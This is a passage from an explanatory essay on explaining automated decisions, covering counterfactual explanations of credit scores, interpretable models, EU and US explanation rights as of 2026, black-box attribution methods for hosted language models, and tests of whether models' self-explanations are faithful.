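where $k$ runs over the items of data and $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on item $k$. (Find how far each person is from the median, then take the median of those distances.) A change counts as small if people vary a lot on that item anyway. This measure also tends to change few items and leave the others alone, which keeps the explanation short.

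Suppose a phone company uses this invented score, with a pass mark of 600:

$$\text{score} = 400 + 2 \times \text{months at address} + 30 \times \text{years of paid bills}$$

An applicant with 40 months at her address and 3 years of paid bills scores 570. She would have passed with either 55 months at her address or 4 years of paid bills. Both explanations are true, so which one should the company give her?

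The formula picks whichever change is nearer, but which one is nearer depends on the other applicants, even if her data and the scoring rule stay the same. If the median absolute deviations are 30 months for time at an address and 1 year for bills, the extra 15 months are a distance of 0.5 and the extra year is a distance of 1, so she hears about her address. If they are 10 months and 2 years, the distances are 1.5 and 0.5, so she hears about her bills.

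Suppose the company mentions only the bills, and she moves to a cheaper apartment the next day. A year later she has 4 years of paid bills, as advised, but only 12 months at her new address, so her score is 400 + 24 + 120 = 544, which is lower than before. The company's explanation was true only if everything else stayed the same, and the company didn't warn her that moving would lower her score.

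Wachter and colleagues recognize that several counterfactuals can be true, and they recommend giving people a varied set. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this isn't enough, because applicants need the change they themselves would find least burdensome. The company usually doesn't know which change that is, and the applicant's own estimate can change once she tries, for example if a raise is harder to get than she thought.

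Companies may also prefer one explanation for their own reasons. A lender would probably rather tell people about their bills than about something that embarrasses the lender, and an experiment by Wachter and colleagues produced embarrassing counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then calculated what each student would have needed for an average prediction. Their first attempts gave nonsensical values, including fractions for race and an earlier grade average of −1.6. After they used a better distance measure and restricted race to the two values in the data, they found that two Black students would have needed both a different exam score and to be white.

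So a counterfactual can show that a model uses race without anyone having to interpret the network's 941 weights. But race can affect the model's output even when a counterfactual doesn't mention it. Three other students got counterfactuals from the same network that mentioned only the exam, and they would have been wrong to conclude that race was irrelevant.

### How much one counterfactual lets an applicant predict

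An applicant who hears only "55 months would have been enough" can predict what will happen if she stays at her current address. She can also spot some errors, since the company must have the wrong data if she has lived there for 60 months. But she can't predict the decision for a neighbor with 2 years of paid bills.

If she hears both counterfactuals, and knows that the score simply adds up points for these two items, she can work out the entire rule for passing. The points (55, 3) and (40, 4) both lie exactly on the pass mark, and the straight line through them is

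$$\text{months} + 15 \times \text{years} = 100.$$

Anyone at or above that line passes. She can predict every decision without knowing the 400, the 2, the 30 or the 600. A competitor could do the same, so a company with a simple secret formula has a reason to give out as few counterfactuals as possible. A score with dozens of items, or one that jumps at certain values, would be much harder to reconstruct.

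The formula itself would have been the best explanation of this score, and a short one. For Dun & Bradstreet's actual score, the Viennese court thought that only the expert's full list would let anyone verify what the company had told CK. CK could use a counterfactual without seeing the formula, but she would have to trust whoever calculated it.

The phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title applies to the person who receives the explanation. Wachter and colleagues ran their searches with Adam, a standard training method that uses gradients, so they needed the model's internals. Someone without gradients can search by trial and error if they can submit as many changed applications as they like. CK had no access to gradients and could not submit unlimited applications.

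### Whether human decisions are any easier to explain

Perhaps this is asking too much of machines, since people can't fully explain their decisions either, as the US law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). A loan officer who turns someone down may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side business would last. A law firm that hires a student can't say how much weight it gave to body language in the interview, and nobody demands that it should.

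Debevoise distinguishes several kinds of explanation for an AI's decision. "Model explainability" means describing the mechanism inside the model, which is mostly out of reach for a language model. "Rationale explainability" only requires the main factors behind the decision. Companies can also describe their process, the design of the system and much of the data. Debevoise compares this to explaining an illness. "I was run down and caught a virus at a party" is accurate and gives a doctor enough to work with, although it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the immune system. The firm concludes that companies can already explain most decisions by generative AI as fully as people expect of a human.

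Debevoise's argument is persuasive about what an applicant needs, since a refused borrower has no use for billions of weights. The difficulty is identifying the main factors. Debevoise concedes that if someone asks a language model for its reasons, the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet its example of an AI that scores résumés assumes that the machine could name the two factors that weighed most heavily. A company can calculate those factors from a points formula, but with a language model it would have to find them some other way, and describing the process doesn't identify them. Dun & Bradstreet described part of its process when it told CK about the equal weighting, but that didn't explain why she was refused a phone contract despite a good score.

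A human officer's stated reasons may also be wrong, and a lender can't test them by giving her the same file again with a longer payment history, because she'll remember the original. The lender can run that test on a model thousands of times. An oddity in a model's scoring also affects everyone the lender scores, as does a false explanation of it, while one officer's odd habit affects only her own applicants. It seems fair to hold a lender to a higher standard when better evidence is easy to get and mistakes affect more people.

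### Using models that people can read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, and she rejects building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that the simpler models are usually as accurate, or nearly so.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and she compares it with three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. They were about as accurate as COMPAS on that data. They also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$,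 or about 73%.

Rudin's evidence on credit comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models predicted as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

Her theory is that this happens because a limited set of data often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of these models and they're varied enough, some are probably simple. She says herself that this is an argument about what is likely. Finding a simple model can take a lot of computing and expertise.

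Rudin also has a good objection to explanations that merely imitate a model. In her datasets, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation that used race could predict a model's outputs fairly well even if the model never used race. She accuses the news organization ProPublica of making this kind of mistake when it fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Whether or not she's right about COMPAS, an explanation can predict a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model works. Counterfactuals calculated on the real model don't have this flaw, since each one is a true statement about that model. Her case against them therefore rests more on who chooses them and what they leave out.

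The main reply available to defenders of opaque models is that Rudin's evidence comes from tables, in which each column already means something, such as "number of missed payments". She acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. Her example for images is a neural network that compares parts of a photo with parts of known photos, which is easier to follow than most networks but much more complex than a three-line rule. A points table also can't process an applicant's letter about why she missed a payment. Wachter and colleagues add that if the law required explanations of a model's internal logic that laypeople could understand, it might rule out many standard methods.

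Rudin proposes banning a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies to report how well readable models perform, so that others can judge whether the black box is worth using. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, in which the company must prove that no readable model performs nearly as well, and predicts that companies would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

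For credit scoring, Rudin's position is stronger. The data are mostly tables, the applicants are often in a weak position, and a readable score lets them object to the rule as well as to their own result. A readable rule can still be objectionable, such as one that predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. But a simple formula wouldn't have helped CK if it was kept secret. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret, and she thinks COMPAS is the second kind. Dun & Bradstreet's score may be too, since an expert expected its formula and intervals to be useful to CK.

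### What the law requires in late 2026

The GDPR right to an explanation that CK relied on is aimed at decisions made without human involvement. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and the phone operator refused the contract. But the Court of Justice had already held, in a 2023 ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

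The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. If a company relies on the output of a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision with serious effects, Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets the affected person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this holds even if a human makes the final decision. The company using the system must provide the explanation, and Article 13 requires the system's provider to give that company instructions containing the information it needs to do so.

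Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act with a law known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses whose rules now start on December 2, 2027. Article 13 is one of those rules.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps August 2, 2026, as the general date and postpones only certain parts of the Act, not including Article 86. The law firm Steptoe also writes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their old dates. That would mean applicants have had this right for two months. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed parts, so a lender could argue that it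 owes nothing under Article 86 until December 2027. The text doesn't clearly rule this out.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of the specific reasons a lender refused them. Debevoise gives the example of a letter that mentions a low credit score, two delinquent accounts and too much debt relative to income. The lender doesn't have to disclose every factor or its weight. Such a letter can be less useful than a counterfactual, because an applicant who has lived at her address for 40 months can't learn from "too little time at your address" that she needed 55.

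### Lenders that rent a hosted model

None of these duties requires a company to give the applicant a model's weights, so a lender that rents a hosted model isn't automatically in breach. Whether it can comply depends on what it uses the model for.

Suppose a lender pastes each applicant's file into a hosted language model and asks for "approve" or "refuse". The lender can describe this process, list the data, and quote its prompt, which might include an instruction to give payment history the most weight. But the prompt shows only the principle the lender asked the model to apply, and the GDPR requires the lender to explain the one "actually applied". The model's explanation of its own answer doesn't establish which principle it applied either.

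The lender would get its best evidence by changing the applicant's file and running the model again. Suppose the model approves the real file in 20 of 100 runs, and a version with 55 months at the address in 90 of 100. The lender can then write that the applicant would *probably* have passed with 55 months. But the runs also show that she had a one-in-five chance of approval with no change at all, and she could reasonably complain about that.

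Thorough testing also takes many requests. A file with 20 items can be changed in 20 ways by altering one item and in 190 ways by altering two. Running each version 100 times takes 21,000 requests for a single applicant, even with only one alternative value per item. The lender would have to do this while the provider still offers the same version of the model, or the results might describe a different one.

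A lender might hope for help from the model's provider. European Union law requires suppliers of models used in high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and technical access they'll give the company that builds the system. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can also get documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out that use, so a lender should check for such a statement before it builds anything. Like Article 13, these duties have been postponed, and they don't guarantee access to the weights.

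A lender could avoid most of this by using the hosted model only to read documents. The model would extract "40 months" and "3 years" from the applicant's paperwork, and a published points table would convert them into a score. The applicant could check both numbers against her own records, and the lender could explain the decision exactly, including every change that would have reversed it, without access to the model's internals. A lender that still lets the model decide needs to know which of the 20 items to try changing first, and attribution scores can help it choose.

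## Scoring the words of a prompt: which parts of the input an answer depended on

A lender can delete each of the 20 items in an applicant's file in turn and see which deletions change the model's answer. The result is an attribution, and anyone who can send requests to a hosted model can calculate one. But the lender first has to convert the model's written answers into numbers.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

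Suppose the shop's chatbot gets the question "Can I return these shoes after six weeks?" along with a short document:

- Sentence A: "We accept returns within 30 days."
- Sentence B: "The period starts on the day of delivery."
- Sentence C: "Our stores open at nine."

The model answers, "No, you have 30 days from delivery." The shop deletes A and asks again, and the model answers that the document doesn't give a return period. When the shop restores A and deletes B, the model answers, "No, you have 30 days." Deleting C doesn't change the answer.

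To compare these effects, the shop scores each answer by how close it is to the original one. Let $v(S)$ be the average score when the model sees only the sentences in $S$. Here are some invented scores:

| Sentences the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B, C, or B and C | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

The full document scores 0.9 rather than 1 because the model words its answer a little differently each time.

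The simplest attribution is called leave-one-out. The score for a sentence $s$ is the drop caused by deleting it from the full document $N$:

$$\xi_s = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{s\})$$

This gives A a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, B a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and C a score of 0.

With these numbers, the shop knows the effect of deleting any one sentence, but they're less useful for predicting the effect of deleting two. The numbers for A and B add up to 1.2, but deleting both lowers the score by only 0.8, because B is no use without A.

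Repeated facts cause a worse problem. Suppose a different document has two sentences that each state the full rule, so that $v$ is 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with one or both. Deleting either sentence alone leaves $v$ at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, and the shop might conclude that the model ignored its policy.

The same thing can happen when a model has learned a fact in training. If someone deletes Beyoncé's birthplace from an article and the model still answers "Houston", the birthplace gets a score of zero, even if the model was using the article before the deletion. Changing "Houston" to "Dallas" would be a better test, because a model that then answers "Dallas" is using the article.

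### Averaging over many deletions

LIME, a method from 2016, deletes random combinations of parts and fits a simple formula to the results. Write $z_s = 1$ if part $s$ is still there and $z_s = 0$ if it's gone. LIME then looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(i)})\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_s w_s z_s^{(i)} - v(z^{(i)})\Bigr)^2 + \lambda R(w).$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n$ altered inputs, $\pi$ controls how much each one counts, and $R$ is an optional penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that favors simpler formulas. The weight $w_s$ is the score for part $s$.

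LIME gives A 0.6, B 0.2 and C 0 when it uses all eight combinations from the shop's document, weights them equally and applies no penalty. The fitted formula is off by 0.1 for every combination, because a sum can't represent the fact that B helps only when A is present. If LIME used only the full document and the three single deletions, it would give 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the same as leave-one-out. So the score for A depends on which deletions someone tries.

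Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty document in random order. The Shapley value of a sentence is its average contribution at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\bigl[v(S \cup \{s\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the number of sentences, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in $S$ come before $s$. There are six possible orders for A, B and C. A adds 0.8 in the three orders where it comes after B and 0.4 in the other three, so its value is the average, 0.6. B adds 0.4 in the three orders where it comes after A and nothing in the other three, so its value is 0.2. C adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

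These values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full document and no document. Shapley values also handle the repeated rule better than leave-one-out does, since each of the two sentences gets 0.4. But they're worse at predicting the effect of a single deletion. A's value is 0.6, for example, while deleting A has an effect of 0.8.

They're also expensive. Three sentences have only eight combinations, but 20 have 1,048,576. In practice, researchers calculate approximations.

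### Turning an answer into a number

The shop's scores were invented, but a real user has to get scores from text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares several "scalarizers", which are functions that turn an output into a number.

If the service provides token probabilities, the model doesn't have to write a new answer. The user keeps the original answer, $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, and calculates how probable the model finds it after part of the input $x$ is gone:

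$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This can require the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Without sentence A, for instance, the model may assign "30" a probability so low that an API returning only the 20 most likely tokens would leave it out.

If the service returns only text, the user has to get a new answer for each altered input and compare it with the original answer. One way to compare them is with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Another is BERTScore, which matches the two answers token by token, taking context into account. A third is to use a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

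The choice of scalarizer affects what the attribution explains. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" and the original answer "She was born and raised in Houston." After one deletion, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which answers the question just as well but scores only 0.4 because the words "and raised" are missing. A shop that only cares whether its customers hear "yes" or "no" could use a much cruder scalarizer that gives 1 for the same verdict and 0 for a different one.

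Different scalarizers can also rank the parts of an input differently. For summaries of news articles, rankings based on embeddings and on BERTScore had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each had a correlation of only 0.58 with rankings based on the model's own probabilities.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed attributions for summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. When comparing BERTScore with probabilities, 57% thought BERTScore better explained how the model had written the summary, and 35% chose probabilities. The researchers conclude that users who have only text may sometimes lose nothing. But the participants couldn't observe what the model had actually used, so their votes are evidence only that the explanations were plausible. In the automated tests, the probability-based scores performed well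 whichever scalarizer the researchers used to evaluate them, and the researchers recommend using probabilities when they're available.

### How well deletion scores predict larger deletions

To save requests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score large parts of the text first, then examine only the important ones more closely. For a document with 20 sentences of 15 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 300 altered inputs, while scoring the 20 sentences and then the 15 words of the top-scoring sentence takes 35.

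They combine this with versions of LIME and Shapley values that need less computation. Their LIME uses roughly 5 to 10 altered inputs per part of the text, instead of the thousands LIME uses by default, and deletes at most two or three parts at a time. Their Shapley variant deletes only a part and its near neighbors.

These shortcuts can bring back the problem of repeated facts. If a document states its returns policy in the opening and again on page nine, a method that deletes only neighboring pieces of text together will never delete both copies at once. For the larger models, the researchers used plain leave-one-out to choose which sentences to break up, so they could have missed both copies.

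To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring parts of each input, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. A better attribution should produce a larger change. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the Shapley variant scored 57.0, the LIME variant 56.4 and leave-one-out 54.9. PartitionSHAP, an existing tool, scored 38.5 with at least as many requests. It did better on only one of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

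Leave-one-out performs almost as well as the more elaborate methods, so users on a budget lose little by choosing it. The results also show that attributions have some predictive value, because the test deletes more text at once than the methods did when calculating the scores. But the test covers only deletions, so it doesn't show whether attributions predict the effect of rewriting a sentence.

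The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of an article that had mattered most for their summaries. Deletion scores beat these rankings in every comparison, though not always by much. For DeepSeek-V3, the best deletion method scored 12.7 against 10.5 for the model's own ranking on one set of news articles, and 14.1 against 13.5 on another.

### Broken sentences and chance

Deleting a word can make the rest of the sentence unnatural or change its meaning. Without "30", the shop's policy reads "We accept returns within days", which looks like a typo or a promise to accept returns quickly. If the answer changes, the shop can't tell whether it depended on the number or was affected by the odd wording, as models' answers sometimes are by typos. Deleting whole sentences is usually safer, although a sentence that begins "This also applies to" makes little sense without the one before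 it.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace each word with close synonyms instead. The text stays readable, but a low score then means only that the exact wording doesn't matter much. For example, changing "accept" to "allow" should not change the answer about the shoes, so "accept" would get a low score even if the answer depends on a word with that meaning.

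Their method also deals with chance. Since a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests, one changed answer after one changed word proves very little. Rauba and colleagues therefore collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one (their code uses 40 of each by default). They turn the answers into embeddings and calculate the energy distance between the two groups:

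$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i, y'_j) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i, y_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} d(y'_i, y'_j)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the original answers, $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$ are the answers to the altered prompt, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. If the average distance is 0.30 between answers from different groups, 0.20 within the first group, and 0.22 within the second, then $E = 0.60 - 0.20 - 0.22 = 0.18$.

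To test whether 0.18 could be due to chance, they randomly divide all 80 answers into two new groups and recalculate $E$. They repeat this 500 times and count how often the random groups are at least 0.18 apart. If this happens 10 times, the p-value is 10/500 = 0.02, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Scoring the words of a prompt could expose a dependence that a user wouldn't think to look for. In one example, the answer to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could investigate that without access to the model's internals.

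Another example is a note about a patient with signs of heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model was stable. This conclusion is too strong because the method averages the p-values from all the synonyms for a word. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33 and the word's effect appears insignificant, but a doctor who used the first synonym could still get a different recommendation. A user who tried only one synonym per word would avoid the averaging, but in a long prompt could mistake chance results for real effects. If none of 50 words had any effect, an average of two or three would still have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

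Repeated sampling also requires many queries. Testing three synonyms for each word of a 50-word prompt takes 150 altered prompts, and sampling 40 answers to each makes 6,000 answers. That may be too many for explaining a single sampled answer, but it might be worthwhile for auditing a prompt that a hospital uses every day.

### Asking a cheaper model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining GPT-4o's outputs on 50 examples, with 1,000 altered inputs per explanation, takes 50,000 requests and costs more than $100. They propose calculating the explanations instead on a small open-weight model that a user can run on a consumer graphics card.

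The small model may depend on different words from the expensive one, so Liu and colleagues check in two steps. First, they calculate explanations on both models for a sample of up to 50 inputs and test whether the small model's explanations are at least 90% as good. Then, for each new input, they check that the two models give the same output. If the outputs differ, the user has to pay for an explanation from the expensive model.

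An explanation is good here if it correctly predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered inputs. This is close to Chen and colleagues' test of counterfactual simulatability, except that a fitted formula makes the predictions instead of a human reader. By this measure, explanations made with suitable stand-ins for GPT-4o were over 90% as good as those made with GPT-4o, and the savings reached 88%. On multiple-choice exam questions, stand-ins used through an API saved about 71% on average.

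The 90% figure may sound better than it is. Suppose 85% of the altered inputs get the same output as the original. An empty explanation, which gives every word a score of zero, would then predict 85% of the outputs correctly. If GPT-4o's own explanation predicted 92% correctly, the empty one would have 85/92, or about 92%, of its accuracy.

A practical test by Liu and colleagues gives a better idea of how useful a stand-in is. They used attributions to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping its performance above 90% of the original level. Averaged over eight tasks, random cuts removed 46% of the examples, cuts guided by a stand-in removed 55%, and cuts guided by GPT-4o's own attributions removed 60%. The researchers report that the stand-in achieved 91.7% of GPT-4o's result, but it provided only about two thirds of the improvement over random cuts that GPT-4o's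 own attributions did. It is still useful for someone who wants a shorter prompt.

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, use the closed model even less. They ask GPT-4o mini a question once and keep its answer. Then they give altered versions of the question to Qwen-8B, an open-weight model, and calculate the probability it assigns to that answer each time. They have access to these probabilities because they run Qwen themselves.

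The researchers compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which sends every altered question to the closed model. Both methods used 60 altered versions of each of 50 exam questions, and the researchers had labeled the five most influential words in each question by hand. RoPE-LIME matched the labels better, with an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.37. (F1 combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that the method found.) On another measure, where guessing scores 0.5, RoPE-LIME did only slightly better than guessing, at 0.56, and gSMILE did worse, at 0.43.

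These labels record which words people thought were important, not whether GPT-4o mini's answer depended on those words. If GPT-4o mini answered from memory and Qwen found the same answer in a document, RoPE-LIME would wrongly attribute GPT-4o mini's answer to the document.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that needs no requests to the closed model after training. A small network (181 million parameters) is trained on prompts and answers collected from that model and learns to distinguish real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones. Its outputs are then used to train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the answer.

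In a test on GPT-4o mini's answers, with cases written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first network picked the true source of a sentence over a distractor on the same topic 95.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the network can find where a statement could have come from. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini would have answered differently without that source, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational rather than causal. They can also train the network on the target model's answers to shortened prompts, which gives some evidence of how the target responds to changes. With either kind of training, a user would have to collect new data and retrain the network if the provider replaced the model.

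Rauba and colleagues found that GPT-4's word rankings had a correlation of only 0.14 with GPT-3.5's and −0.07 with Llama-3-8B's. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but noise may explain part of the difference. If the effects of most synonyms are too small to distinguish from chance, as in the heart failure example, the rankings partly reflect noise and would differ even between identical models. Liu and colleagues also kept only inputs on which both models gave the same output, and they worked mostly with short answers such as "positive" or "negative". Stand-ins are probably reasonable for that kind of task, after a check against the target, but the case for them is much weaker for long, open-ended answers.

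### When methods disagree

Different methods can disagree even when they explain the same output of the same model. Rezaee and colleagues compared several methods on short biographies a model had written from lists of facts. They counted how often the sentence one method scored highest was among another method's top two.

The sentence that leave-one-out ranked highest was among LIME's top sentences in 63% of cases, and LIME's highest-ranked sentence was among leave-one-out's top sentences in 76%. Both methods remove sentences and measure how much less probable the answer becomes, yet they often differed on which sentences mattered most. Agreement between leave-one-out and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients and therefore needs the model's internals, was 41% to 49%. Agreement was only 12% to 13% between leave-one-out and attention rollout, which traces how strongly the model's layers connect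 each output word to each input word.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out can give two repeated sentences a score of zero while Shapley values give each of them 0.4, because leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one sentence, and Shapley values average a sentence's effect over many combinations of the other sentences. But a user who sees only colored highlights won't know which measure the colors represent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn that a model's developer could steer such explanations to hide undesirable behavior, so they suggest having someone else calculate them.

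### Why some scores can't beat guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes in its input. Shapley values are one example. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its average output on some baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the scores it gives for the first model are the sums of the scores it gives for the other two.

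Shapley values can satisfy completeness without showing what deleting a sentence would do. In the document with the repeated rule, either sentence is enough for the full answer. In another document, both sentences might be necessary, with $v$ at 0.1 when neither or only one is present and 0.9 when both are. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both documents, but deleting one sentence has no effect in the first document and lowers the score by 0.8 in the second.

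The theorem is about numerical inputs and how the model behaves near the actual input. Suppose a credit model uses only the number of months at an address, and its output is 0.1 at the baseline of 0 months and 0.9 at an applicant's 40 months. Any complete method must give "months" a score of 0.8, whether the output keeps rising after 40 months or starts to fall, so the applicant can't learn from the score whether one more month would help.

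Bilodeau and colleagues show that this isn't limited to one badly chosen example. Take any rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether a model behaves in a certain way near the input. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of correctly answering "yes" for the worst-case model that does behave this way, and the specificity its chance of correctly answering "no" for the worst-case model that doesn't. Then

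$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1.

The theorem holds only if the possible models are flexible enough to behave differently near the input without changing their scores, as neural networks easily are, and if the baseline includes inputs outside the small region the user is asking about. It doesn't apply to a model that is just a weighted sum, because the output of such a model changes at the same rate everywhere. It also doesn't apply to leave-one-out or, generally, to LIME, because their scores don't have to be complete. In the shop's example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.2 instead of 0.8. Both methods could still be unreliable. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that Shapley values fail on every model.

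The best way around the theorem is to decide which change matters and test it directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The lender can answer the applicant's question with one altered input, a file with 41 months, run as many times as needed.

Attributions can still help the lender decide what to test. Deleting the 20 items in a file one at a time and running every version 100 times takes 2,000 requests. If four items stand out, the lender can try a changed value for each one and for each of the six pairs, which takes another 1,000. That's about 3,000 requests instead of the 21,000 needed to try every item and every pair. But if two items contain the same information, such as a payment history and a summary of it, both may score close to zero, and the lender would leave out the pair that mattered most.

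## Asking the model why: self-explanations of a heart-disease prediction

Asking a model "Why?" takes one request and gets a reply in plain English, whereas scoring the 20 items in an applicant's file by deletion takes about 2,000 requests. The model's self-explanation may be plausible without being faithful, but a user can check whether it helps to predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

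In one task, the model has to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The patient is a man in his forties with chest pain that doesn't suggest angina. His cholesterol, blood pressure, blood sugar and resting ECG are normal, and exercise doesn't bring on angina. The model gives an answer, a detailed explanation, a list of the most important factors and a confidence level.

### Predicting the answer for the next patient

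Suppose the model answers "no heart disease" and gives the man's age as one of its main reasons. A second model, called the predictor, then gets a description of another patient, who is over 60 but otherwise identical, and has to predict the first model's answer for him. It does this once with only the first model's answer about the younger man, and once with the explanation as well. If the explanation leads the predictor to switch from "no" to "yes", and the first model does answer "yes", the explanation was useful.

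Mayne and colleagues repeat this for many pairs of patients and calculate the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means that they didn't change accuracy, and a negative score means that they lowered it.

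The similar patients come from the same medical dataset and differ from the original patient in at most two items. Changing records artificially can produce impossible patients. An earlier method that Mayne and colleagues tried on breast cancer records produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Heart disease was one of seven datasets. The others covered diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, employees who quit, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each of the seven supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors.

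Explanations from all 18 models helped. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so they were still wrong about 18% of the time. Some of these errors are due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated this effect for Qwen 3 32B by collecting many answers to each question. A predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have had an NSG of 78%. The actual NSG was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

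These scores don't measure whether the diagnosis is right. On the heart-disease data, the models classified only 48% to 61% of patients correctly. A patient who gets a faithful explanation learns what the model based its answer on, which may be a poor guide to whether he has heart disease.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything specific about the model that wrote it. The predictors predicted changes too often. When the first model's answer stayed the same from one patient to the next, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. Perhaps any sensible paragraph about heart disease would have reduced these errors as much.

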